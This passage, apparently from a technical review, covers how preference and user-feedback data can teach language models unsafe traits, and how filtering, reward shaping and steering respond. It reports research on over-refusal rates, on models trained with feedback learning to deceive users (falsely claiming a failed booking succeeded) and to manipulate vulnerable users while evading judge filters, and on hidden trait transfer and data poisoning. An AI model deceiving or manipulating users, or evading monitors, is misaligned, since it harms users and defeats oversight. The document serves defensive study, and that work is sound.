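| Change to the preference data | Fall in the harmful-answer rate |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels of those 30,000 pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

The percentages are reductions relative to the original rate, not percentage points. Removing 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, did not lower mathematics or instruction-following scores, nor did it increase over-refusal on XSTest. Swapping the labels slightly lowered mathematics scores. The advantage of swapping is consistent with the SafeDPO experiments, although no guard model labelled the answers here. Removing whole sources worked even better, so developers should record which model wrote each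 answer.

Goodfire also ranked the same pairs with a DPO version of LESS, a gradient-based method, and with GPT-5-mini, which rated how much more toxic the chosen answer was than the rejected one. Both alternatives did better than the probe when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs, but the probe did best overall. Scoring the full dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with GPT-5-mini. The $30 excludes the work of finding the behaviour and building the probe. Building the probe also requires a model already trained with DPO on the unfiltered data.

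In nearly all of the highest-scoring pairs, the preferred response complies and the rejected one refuses, but not all of these pairs are clear mistakes. In one, the user requests a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, which many developers would allow. In one of the lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred response refuses to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme. The direction seems to measure compliance more than harm, so swapping the preferred and rejected responses in every high-scoring pair could teach a model to refuse requests its developer considers acceptable.

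Goodfire also grouped random training pairs and test prompts by the similarity of their activations. In one group, the test prompts were harmful requests that the DPO model had started to comply with, even though the preferred response in the related training pairs was a refusal. Those pairs evidently didn't outweigh the ones that trained the model to comply. Counting the safe-over-unsafe pairs in a dataset therefore doesn't show whether the model will learn from them.

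Many other behaviours are much harder to remove. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a partly trained version of OLMo 3 on about 25,000 SFT examples, then tried to filter out seven traits, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples usually worked no better than removing the same number at random, whichever ranking method they used. Only about 0.2% of the examples validated feelings, but deleting 10% of the data did not make the model do it less. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the same traits, which suggests that the model had acquired them earlier and that almost any assistant-style data brought them out.

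Refusal was the exception. Removing the examples that probes or a language-model judge ranked highest for refusal made the model refuse less, and adding such examples to the coding data brought refusals back. Rosser and Lee removed refusals of potentially harmful requests, so a filter that wrongly flags such refusals could make the finished model less safe.

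## Filters in real training pipelines and on user feedback

In most filtering experiments, researchers mix known harmful examples into ordinary data. Developers of released models have a messier task. They combine hundreds of thousands of examples from many sources, mainly to make the model more capable, and don't know in advance which ones will make it less safe.

### What developers report

The Allen Institute for AI documented its Olmo 3 models unusually fully, releasing the data and intermediate checkpoints for every stage of training (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Dolci, the data collection used after pre-training, covers mathematics, coding, following instructions and general conversation. Its preference pairs follow Delta Learning, which relies on a clear difference in quality between the two answers. For the Instruct models, which answer without a long written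 chain of reasoning, the developers added multi-turn conversations and adjusted answer lengths to encourage concise replies.

Selecting response pairs for a gap in general quality can favour a detailed harmful answer over a short refusal. The finished dataset is public, so other researchers can check whether such pairs remain, regardless of any earlier screening.

According to the *Index SLM Technical Report*, the developers of the small Index-1.9B models filtered their SFT data for quality, reducing it from more than ten million instructions with answers to fewer than 100,000. They used clustering to preserve variety and a reward model to score quality. They also used a reward model to score sampled answers for the writing part of their preference data. In its account of SFT and DPO, the report describes no separate step for removing harmful answers, although the developers did build preference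 pairs for safety.

A reward model is probably not a good substitute for a harmfulness filter. In the BeaverTails experiments, helpfulness scores had no significant correlation with safety labels. The Index developers also used a reward model to select about 80,000 role-playing dialogues. If that model mainly rewards staying in character, a threat from a convincing villain could score well.

The LLM-jp-4 developers did require chosen answers to reach a minimum safety score, but only on one set of safety prompts.

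Developers often report the safety of the finished model, but it is hard to tell how much of it comes from filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Beam's safety training included reinforcement learning, so the choice of training data only partly explains these figures.

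### Examining Dolci before training on it

Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for unwanted lessons in Dolci. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a language model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active on any one token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as an apology or a passage of scripture, so researchers can use them to describe what a text contains.

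The autoencoder had about 65,000 features, which the researchers sorted into 814 groups that tend to be active together. They then looked for groups that appeared more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones, or the reverse:

1. Record which features are active in each answer, ignoring any that are active on 1% of its tokens or fewer.
2. Sort the preference pairs into 512 clusters by the features found in either answer, without using the preference labels.
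3. For each pair and each group of features, compute a score u.
4. Compare the average u inside a cluster with the average in the rest of the data.

The score is

u = ( features active only in the chosen answer − features active only in the rejected answer ) / features in the group

Suppose a group has 20 features related to refusing. If the rejected answer activates eight of them and the chosen answer none, u is −8/20, or −0.4. If u averages −0.2 in a cluster about weapons and 0.02 elsewhere, the difference is −0.22, which suggests that the labels in that cluster discourage refusals. Comparing the cluster with the rest of the data corrects for patterns across the whole dataset, such as chosen answers being longer and therefore activating more features of every kind.

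Ignoring the labels in step 2 matters because clusters built from the labels would automatically show a preference. The researchers also split the data in half and kept only patterns that pointed the same way in both halves.

Bhalla and colleagues compared the method's predictions with the actual changes in a model's answers after DPO. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation between feature groups (R² = 0.9). A version that looks for lessons tied to particular kinds of prompt had a lower R² of 0.58, partly because many of those prompt clusters make up only about 0.1% of the data. Both figures cover features of every kind, including formatting and tone, so neither measures how reliably the method finds harmful lessons.

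One of the patterns it found was a set of pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests. The researchers then compared models before and after DPO on several benchmarks, with these harmful-answer rates:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% |

The rate rose in all four models, though only slightly in the 7B model. It rose most in the 70B model, which the researchers trained on a different mixture of about 337,000 pairs. Dolci is therefore not the only widely used preference dataset that can have this effect.

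DPO also made the models more willing to answer harmless requests. On harmless prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark, refusals fell from 10–12% after SFT to 0–2.4% after DPO. The preference data seems to have taught the models to comply with requests in general, whether harmless or harmful.

### Filtering, reward shaping and steering

Bhalla and colleagues tried three ways of protecting refusals during DPO. All three use a refusal direction in the SFT model's activations, which is the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. An answer's refusal score, s, is its highest projection onto that direction at any token.

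Data filtering drops the pairs in which the rejected answer has a much higher refusal score than the chosen one. The researchers tried dropping up to 5% of the data, or about 13,000 pairs in Dolci.

**Reward shaping** keeps every pair but changes the loss:

L = −log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) + λ( s_w − s_l ) )

Here r̂ is the implicit reward from DPO, s_w and s_l are the standardised refusal scores of the chosen and rejected answers, and λ is a negative number that sets the strength of the correction. Take λ = −2 and two answers whose refusal scores differ by 1.5. At the start of training, the weights on the update are:

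| Pair | Ordinary DPO | Data filtering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance chosen over refusal | 0.5 | 0, because the pair is gone | 0.05 |
| Refusal chosen over compliance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

Filtering and reward shaping have almost the same effect on the first pair, but on the second, reward shaping nearly doubles the weight and keeps it above 0.5 until the gap between the implicit rewards reaches 3. This correction works much like the margin in SafeDPO, except that its size depends on the refusal scores. A filter can keep a model from learning a behavior by deleting the pairs that train it, but it gives no extra weight to the pairs that train the opposite behavior.

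**Activation steering** changes the model's activations during training but not afterwards. In the first version, the researchers pushed the activations away from refusal while the model trained on chosen refusals, so that it would learn to compensate by refusing more strongly. This worked poorly in the larger models, and the refusal direction lost some of its influence over the trained model's behaviour. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to bypass the intervention.

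A second version dealt with pairs in which the rejected answer is a refusal. The researchers pushed the model's activations towards refusal while it processed that answer. Because this push accounted for the refusal, training did less to weaken the model's own tendency to refuse. The 70B model's harmful-answer rate was 8.8% with this version and 17.9% with the first.

The table gives harmful-answer rates for the best setting of each method, using the first version of steering.

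| Model | DPO alone | Data filtering | Reward shaping | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 9.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% | 11.6% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Reward shaping gave the lowest rate in every model. None of the three methods lowered average accuracy on the reasoning benchmarks by more than about one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

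Reward shaping looks less attractive once over-refusal is included. These are the shares of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the same models refused:

| Model | After SFT | DPO alone | Data filtering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 15.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 10.4% | 2.0% | 6.8% | 19.6% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 10.0% | 0% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 11.6% | 2.4% | 6.0% | 14.4% |

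In three of the four models, reward shaping raised over-refusal above its level after SFT, while filtering kept most of DPO's improvement. Bhalla and colleagues favour reward shaping, partly because developers can adjust λ to change the balance. A developer who wants a chatbot that seldom refuses ordinary questions could reasonably prefer filtering, or a weaker λ than those in the table.

Filtering also brought three of the models well below their harmful-answer rate after SFT, and brought Llama level with it. Blocking harmful lessons alone should at best return a model to that rate. The filtered models probably did better because Dolci and the 70B mixture also contain pairs that reward refusing harmful requests, which had more effect once filtering removed the pairs that taught the opposite. How much a filter can improve safety therefore depends on the good examples it leaves in the data.

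Filtering always worked best when it dropped 5%, the largest share the researchers tried. A larger cut might have lowered the harmful-answer rate further, or it might have started to remove pairs that correct over-refusal.

### Behaviour that grew despite the filter

A filter can also remove individual words from a preference pair instead of the whole pair. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in about 5% of the SFT data and 5% of the preference data, then filtered out words associated with each trait before DPO. One trait, working the word "goblin" into explanations, appeared in half of a model's answers to benchmark questions. Word-level filtering was less reliable for broad traits such as formality and overconfidence, which are spread across an answer, as harmful advice usually is.

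Filtering whole pairs had little effect on some narrow behaviours. Dolci contains requests for crude comic stories in which film and television characters break wind. In the paper's examples, the chosen answer is the story and the rejected answer is a refusal. Two filters were meant to stop DPO from strengthening this behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. One removed a cluster of similar prompts (0.3% of the data), and the other removed prompts that contained terms for flatulence (0.1%). A language model then rated the answers to 100 test prompts from 1 to 7 for the typical features of such stories.

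| Training | Average rating |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.26 |
| DPO, no filter | 3.87 |
| DPO, cluster removed | 3.91 |
| DPO, keyword matches removed | 3.83 |

DPO increased the behaviour by about the same amount with or without a filter. The researchers searched the SFT data and found a much larger cluster of the same kind of story. Their explanation is that SFT had already taught the behaviour and that other fan fiction in the preference data then strengthened it. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because they did not filter the SFT data and retrain.

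The stories are more tasteless than dangerous, and many developers would allow them, but the same problem could arise with harmful advice. If the SFT data contains examples of a harmful behaviour, a developer who filters only the preference data may miss the examples that matter most.

Links to sources on sensitive subjects followed a similar pattern. On 100 prompts asking for such sources, the SFT model produced 37 links that did not work and the DPO model produced 412. Removing the 9,732 pairs whose chosen answers contained web addresses, nearly 4% of Dolci, only reduced the DPO model's number to 354. The researchers count every link that fails an automatic check as invented. That probably includes some real pages that have moved or that block such checks, but those pages can't explain a tenfold increase. The remaining pairs may have rewarded long answers with lists of resources, which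 a model can easily fill with made-up addresses.

### Separating helpful users from trolls

Live users can give a thumbs-down to a good answer out of spite or a thumbs-up to a bad one by mistake, and reading the text cannot solve this problem. For example, a filter that checks answers for harm would miss a spiteful thumbs-down because it would find nothing wrong with the answer.

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) at Meta made an early attempt to screen the people as well as the text. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, they trained a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using labels supplied by users, some of whom were trolls. They took messages with reliable labels, assigned about ten to each simulated user, and corrupted some users' labels. In the main test, half of the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Each training set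 had only 200 messages.

To find suspicious labels, the researchers divided the training data into parts. For each part, they trained a classifier on the other parts and compared its predictions with the users' labels, so no classifier was tested on labels it had been trained on. They could then remove individual examples where the prediction and the label differed, remove every example from users whose labels differed from the predictions too often, or do both.

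A user's whole record is stronger evidence of trolling than a single disagreement with the classifier. Suppose the classifier disagrees with 30% of a helpful user's labels and 60% of a troll's. For any one label, a disagreement is then only twice as likely if the user is a troll. Over ten labels, a troll has an 83% chance of at least five disagreements and a helpful user has a 15% chance, so a troll is more than five times as likely to have such a record.

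A gentler method combines both kinds of evidence in one score:

score = α · f(example) + (1 − α) · average f over the user's other examples

Here f is the probability that the classifier assigns to the user's label, and α sets how much the individual example counts. With α = 0.5, a label with f = 0.5 scores 0.7 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but only 0.35 if they average 0.2. A threshold between these scores would keep the label in the first case and remove it in the second.

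The table shows the average of the final classifier's error rates on safe and unsafe messages, so guessing gives 50%. The last column covers users Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who write nothing but subtly unsafe messages and label them all safe.

| Screening | Helpful users only | Half ordinary trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove examples | 5% | 19% | 31% |
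| Remove users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove users and examples | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Combined score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing both whole users and individual examples worked best against ordinary trolls. This method caught 83% of the troll data, although only 54% of what it removed was troll data. Discarding good labels did little harm, and when every user was helpful, the method raised the error rate by just one percentage point. Removing only whole users did worse than removing individual examples, partly because even the trolls gave some correct labels.

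All of these methods made results worse against gaslight trolls. The training data had no correctly labelled examples of the trolls' subtle messages, so the classifier could not learn to detect their false labels, and it probably removed useful data from helpful users instead. The equivalent in preference data would be a group of users who reward only harmful answers that look innocent. A guard model trained on other data might recognise some of those answers.

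Ju and colleagues also tested the idea on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the public. Crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages to be poor and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of all messages. On 527 messages from 81 conversations, scoring each message in light of the user's other messages identified bad ones better than scoring it alone. This test detected bad messages rather than bad ratings, and none of the study's experiments tuned a chatbot on the screened feedback. To apply the method to thumbs-up data, a developer would also need several ratings from each user, which many users may never give.

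### When sincere users reward harmful answers

Screening for trolls assumes that trustworthy users reward good answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when those users don't. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. They then trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. After each round, the updated model held new conversations and received new ratings.

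There were four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the behaviour |
| Booking help | News of a successful booking, although the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The good experience that follows the harmful choice | To leave out the risks |
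| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The model almost always behaved well at the start, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The experiment shows that training on such feedback can produce this behaviour, but not how often real users give such feedback. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated reactions are unrealistic, particularly in the advice setting, where the harmful choice always turns out well for the user.

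In a further experiment with the therapy conversations, the researchers made only some users vulnerable, adding background details that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would see only about two vulnerable users on average, and could easily conclude that the model was safe.

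Standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy also missed much of the problem, often scoring the manipulative models no worse than the original. Mixing safety data into the training improved these scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, so the scores could have falsely reassured a developer who relied on them.

Williams and colleagues also tried several ways of using a language model as a judge to remove problematic conversations before each round of training. Filtering was somewhat more effective than adding safety data, but it helped in some settings and backfired in others, and it sometimes led the model to learn subtler forms of manipulation.

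A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that 10% of the conversations with a thumbs-up contain open manipulation and 2% contain subtle manipulation, and that the judge catches 95% of the open kind but only 20% of the subtle kind. After filtering, the conversations with open manipulation that remain equal 0.5% of the original number, and those with subtle manipulation equal 1.6%. Manipulation falls sharply overall, but the subtle kind's share of it rises from a sixth to about three quarters. The next round of training rewards what remains, and the updated model produces new conversations for the same judge. A filter on a fixed dataset doesn't have this problem, because the examples don't change in response to what it misses.

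In the booking conversations, a judge that can see the failed booking should easily catch a false claim of success. It is harder for the judge to object when the model asks whether the user really wants to visit New York in such bad weather, since that could be a sensible question.

Removing untrustworthy users would not help here either, because no user can see that the booking tool has failed, and even the most careful one might reward the lie. Checking the model's claims against the tool's record would catch the lie. For the therapy conversations, a developer could ignore ratings from users who seem vulnerable, but would have to identify those users and would also lose their honest complaints about bad advice. It may be safer not to use ratings as a reward in such conversations.

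## When removing harmful text does not remove the behaviour

A filter can remove a harmful example only if the text contains a detectable sign of harm. Since 2025, researchers have trained models on text that would look harmless to a careful reader, and the models have still picked up unwanted traits. Other researchers worry that a model becomes harder to make safe if it has seen too little harmful text.

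### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered the first effect and named it in *Subliminal Learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, which goes like this:

1. The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, such as cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
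3. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

A student model trained only on numbers from a teacher model with a favourite animal names that animal more often than it did before. Cloud and colleagues found this reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but only for a few animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. They compared each student with a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal. Misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student in this way.

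The effect usually requires the teacher and student to come from the same base model. It almost vanished when Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers from GPT-4o. If the numbers contained a code that any model could learn, Qwen would presumably have learned it too.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depended on the rank of the LoRA adapter, which sets how many parameters training can change, and on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Qwen named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters. The table gives the share of answers that named the wolf, using the rank with the strongest effect in each row.

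| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT's | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

Nief and colleagues' conclusion that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA may be too reassuring. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) saw almost no effect in two Llama models with the usual training method. The effect appeared when they added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt, and also when they trained only the table that turns tokens into numbers. A developer who changes the training set-up for some other reason could therefore bring out a trait that had not appeared in an earlier run.

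### Why the numbers carry the trait

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains the role of the shared base model. A simplified version takes only a few lines. Let θ be the parameters of the base model, and let the teacher be a slightly changed copy, θ + Δ. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that describes how the output responds to each parameter. The student starts at θ and takes one small step of size η to bring its output closer to the teacher's:

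student's step = η JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

Δ · η JᵀJΔ = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If Δ increased the teacher's preference for owls, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers will tend to increase the student's preference too. A student with a different base model has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

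The theorem does not establish how large the effect will be, and the overlap may be tiny. It also applies to a teacher whose parameters have changed, whereas many experiments only give the teacher an instruction. Hu, Koyejo and Potts prove a companion result for that case. With unlimited, unfiltered data, no other system prompt predicts the teacher's answers better than the one that produced them. On real number lists, the average loss was 0.410 with the teacher's instruction and 0.516 with Qwen's default prompt. The instruction measurably affects the digits, even when the student fails to learn from that effect.

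### Traits in preference labels and ordinary pairs

The teacher writes the training text in number experiments, but in preference tuning a judge can influence the model just by choosing between answers. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had an unbiased student write five number lists for each prompt. A judge biased towards one animal then determined which list became the chosen answer and which became the rejected one.

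After DPO on these pairs, the student's preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than in a control model trained with a neutral judge. When the researchers swapped the labels, it was 7.9 points lower. Both datasets contained the same text, so a filter applied to the two answers without their labels could not have distinguished them.

The judge used by Magistrali and colleagues picked a best and a worst list out of five, which allows 20 outcomes, or about 4.3 bits of information per pair, rather than the one bit they describe. The judge and student were also copies of the same model, and the effect was weak for pandas. The experiment shows that the labels alone can transmit a trait, but an ordinary judge comparing two answers could convey less information with each choice.

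Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, found hidden effects in ordinary preference data that was not generated by a biased teacher model. They took a large public dataset and selected subsets of pairs that leaned very slightly towards a target behaviour. Models trained on these subsets favoured a particular animal, answered in a foreign language or took on the persona of an evil ruler. Shetty (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, adds that the researchers had removed every example mentioning the animal and kept only English text in the language experiment.

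Their explanation starts from a regularity in language models. For a system prompt s, a user's prompt p and an answer r,

log P( r | p, s ) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Here φ and ψ turn text into vectors of around 10,000 numbers. Every behaviour that a system prompt can describe corresponds to a direction in that space, and nearly every training pair points slightly along or against that direction, whatever the pair is about.

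Small pushes add up when they are in the same direction. Suppose each of 25,000 preference pairs pushes the model by 0.05 towards a trait and by 1 in a random, unrelated direction. The pushes towards the trait total 1,250, while the random ones mostly cancel and leave about 158. Within a single pair, though, the unrelated push is much larger, so a reader who examines one pair or a guard model that scores examples one at a time can easily miss the trait.

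Several conditions limit the finding:

- **Deliberate selection.** When Hu, Koyejo and Potts repeated the experiment, they chose 25,000 pairs out of 740,000. Random subsets of the same size did not have the same effect.
- **Varied data.** Aden-Ali and colleagues expect the effect to be weaker in SFT data, where the examples tend to point in similar directions.
- **Similar representations.** The effect carried over to other model families, unlike the number lists. The theory explains this by assuming that different models represent prompts and answers in roughly the same way.

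*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that selecting pairs this way made models more sycophantic with a generic preference dataset, but made little difference with data from Delta Learning, the method used to build Dolci's preference pairs.

That paper also describes a behaviour that nobody deliberately planted in the data. OLMo 3 7B became sycophantic during DPO on Dolci, and six other preference-tuning methods produced at least as much sycophancy. The researchers tried to filter out the sycophancy with the kind of activation probe that Goodfire had used against harmful compliance, but removing up to 60,000 pairs, nearly a quarter of the dataset, had only a weak effect. If most of the pairs each encourage agreement slightly, as the log-linear account would suggest, no small group of pairs is responsible for the sycophancy.

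An attacker could try to exploit such effects. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a planted bias could survive all 11 data-level defences they tested, so they recommend auditing the trained model as well.

### When a model has seen too little harm

Developers have long filtered toxic text out of pre-training data. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), filtering out 9% of a large text collection reduced the model's toxic output by about 18%, but also made the model about 1% worse at recognising toxicity. That trade looks favourable, but the study measured models straight after pre-training, and most people only use models that have been tuned further.

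Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, studied both stages together. Building on Lee and colleagues' finding that DPO bypasses a network's toxic components without removing them, they reasoned that bypassing them might work better if the model represented toxicity more distinctly. A network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so rare concepts share directions with unrelated ones, and suppressing a rare concept disturbs the others.

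To test this, they trained versions of the small model Olmo-1B from scratch. Each was trained on the same amount of clean web text, plus text from the anonymous forum 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. Probes inside the network detected toxicity slightly better after training with 4chan text. The researchers then applied several treatments, including steering, which shifts the activations while the model writes. They used Perspective to score the models' continuations from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP).

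| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, no 4chan | RTP, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to avoid toxicity | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Without treatment, the model trained partly on 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the model trained on clean text, but after every treatment in the table it was less toxic. DPO lowered its ToxiGen score by 22 points and the clean model's by less than 3. The benefit of adding 4chan text had a limit, since the score after DPO was higher with 20% 4chan text than with 10%.

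Li and colleagues' experiment used one small model and two training runs per mixture, which is too little to support their claim of a definitive answer on whether developers should filter toxic text from pre-training data. The versions trained with 4chan text were also trained on more text overall. Perspective's scores are a poor measure of polite but dangerous advice.

Filtering has had much more durable results with specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on dangerous areas of biology. Their filter first searched documents for technical terms from a list. The strictest version removed every document with at least two of these terms, or 8% to 9% of the data. A milder version passed some of the matching documents to a classifier, which could return them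 to the training set.

The filtered models knew much less about the removed subject and did as well as before on others. They still lacked most of the knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about that subject. Safeguards added after pre-training failed after less than a tenth as much training. The filtered models could still use the information when it was in the prompt.

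O'Brien and colleagues contrast this with toxicity. They tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful text, and found that these did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that the results differ because models learn knowledge and propensities differently. A precise fact comes from a few documents, so a model that never sees them can't easily work it out. Being rude, or trying to help with a harmful request, takes no special knowledge and can emerge from almost any text. This explanation fits both sets of results, but they present it as speculation, and their own filtering experiments covered only one subject.

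### What this implies for preference pairs

All of these experiments filtered pre-training data, which removes only examples of harm. A preference-data filter that deletes pairs ranking a safe response above an unsafe one also removes the signal that teaches the model to prefer the safe response.

Filtering preference data can't produce the kind of ignorance that O'Brien and colleagues achieved, because the model has already finished pre-training. Preference datasets can also be much smaller. At 300 tokens per answer, the pairs used for the smaller LLM-jp-4 model come to only about 93 million tokens, or 0.02% of the text in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. Deleting every harmful answer from such a dataset would change little of what the model knows.

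Preference tuning mostly changes propensities, such as whether the model complies with a request. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, removing text works least well for propensities, and contrasting examples are most valuable for them. SafeDPO's advantage over simply deleting pairs is consistent with this, and so is one of Li and colleagues' results. They found that adding 10% 4chan text improved the ToxiGen score by 11 points after DPO but by less than 2 after SFT, which has no rejected answers. This comparison is only suggestive because DPO and SFT used different data.

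These findings don't justify keeping harmful chosen answers. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the toxic text came early in training, made the model worse, and helped only because a later stage corrected the damage. Preference tuning is often one of the last stages, so there may be no later correction. The case for keeping harmful text applies only to pairs where the safe answer is chosen over the unsafe one. These studies did not vary the proportion of harmful rejected answers, so the best proportion is unknown.

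### Catching what a text filter misses

One response is to look for the behaviour a dataset teaches instead of harmful wording. Hu, Koyejo and Potts built SALVE to do this. It replaces the system prompt with a set of adjustable numbers and tunes them until the unchanged model predicts the training data as well as possible. It then asks the model to put this prompt into words and keeps the sentences that best fit the data. When the training data was the number lists, 18 of 20 runs produced a prompt that named the teacher's animal.

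The tool also worked on preference pairs selected to teach sycophancy or misalignment. For almost all of the five models tested, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which another model could guess the hidden trait. Random pairs almost always produced generic prompts. But the prompts can include made-up content, such as a digression about carbohydrates in a prompt about flattery. The researchers also tried the tool only on datasets built to have a hidden effect. And because the tool describes the data as a whole, a developer who gets a worrying result still has to find out which source to drop.

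Using a teacher or judge from a different model family should prevent most of the effect seen with number lists. The LLM-jp-4 developers chose gpt-oss-120b as their judge, though probably for other reasons. However, the Index developers found that refusals worked better when their own model wrote them. Using a different family also does not protect against the subsets that Aden-Ali and colleagues selected, which worked across families.

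The remaining option is to test the trained model. This can reveal a trait whether it came from the wording, the labels or an earlier stage, as with the fan fiction that Llama had already learned from its SFT data. The test should compare the model before and after preference tuning, using questions unrelated to the training data and the system prompts that customers will use. One of Nief and colleagues' student models named the wolf in 98% of its answers under ChatGPT's system prompt and in fewer than 1% under Qwen's, so a developer who tested only with Qwen's prompt would have found nothing unusual.

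A test can find a trait only if it includes questions about it, and few developers would think to ask a chatbot about wolves. A tool like SALVE could help by guessing what a model might learn from the data, even if its output is unreliable, because a wrong guess means only a few extra test questions.
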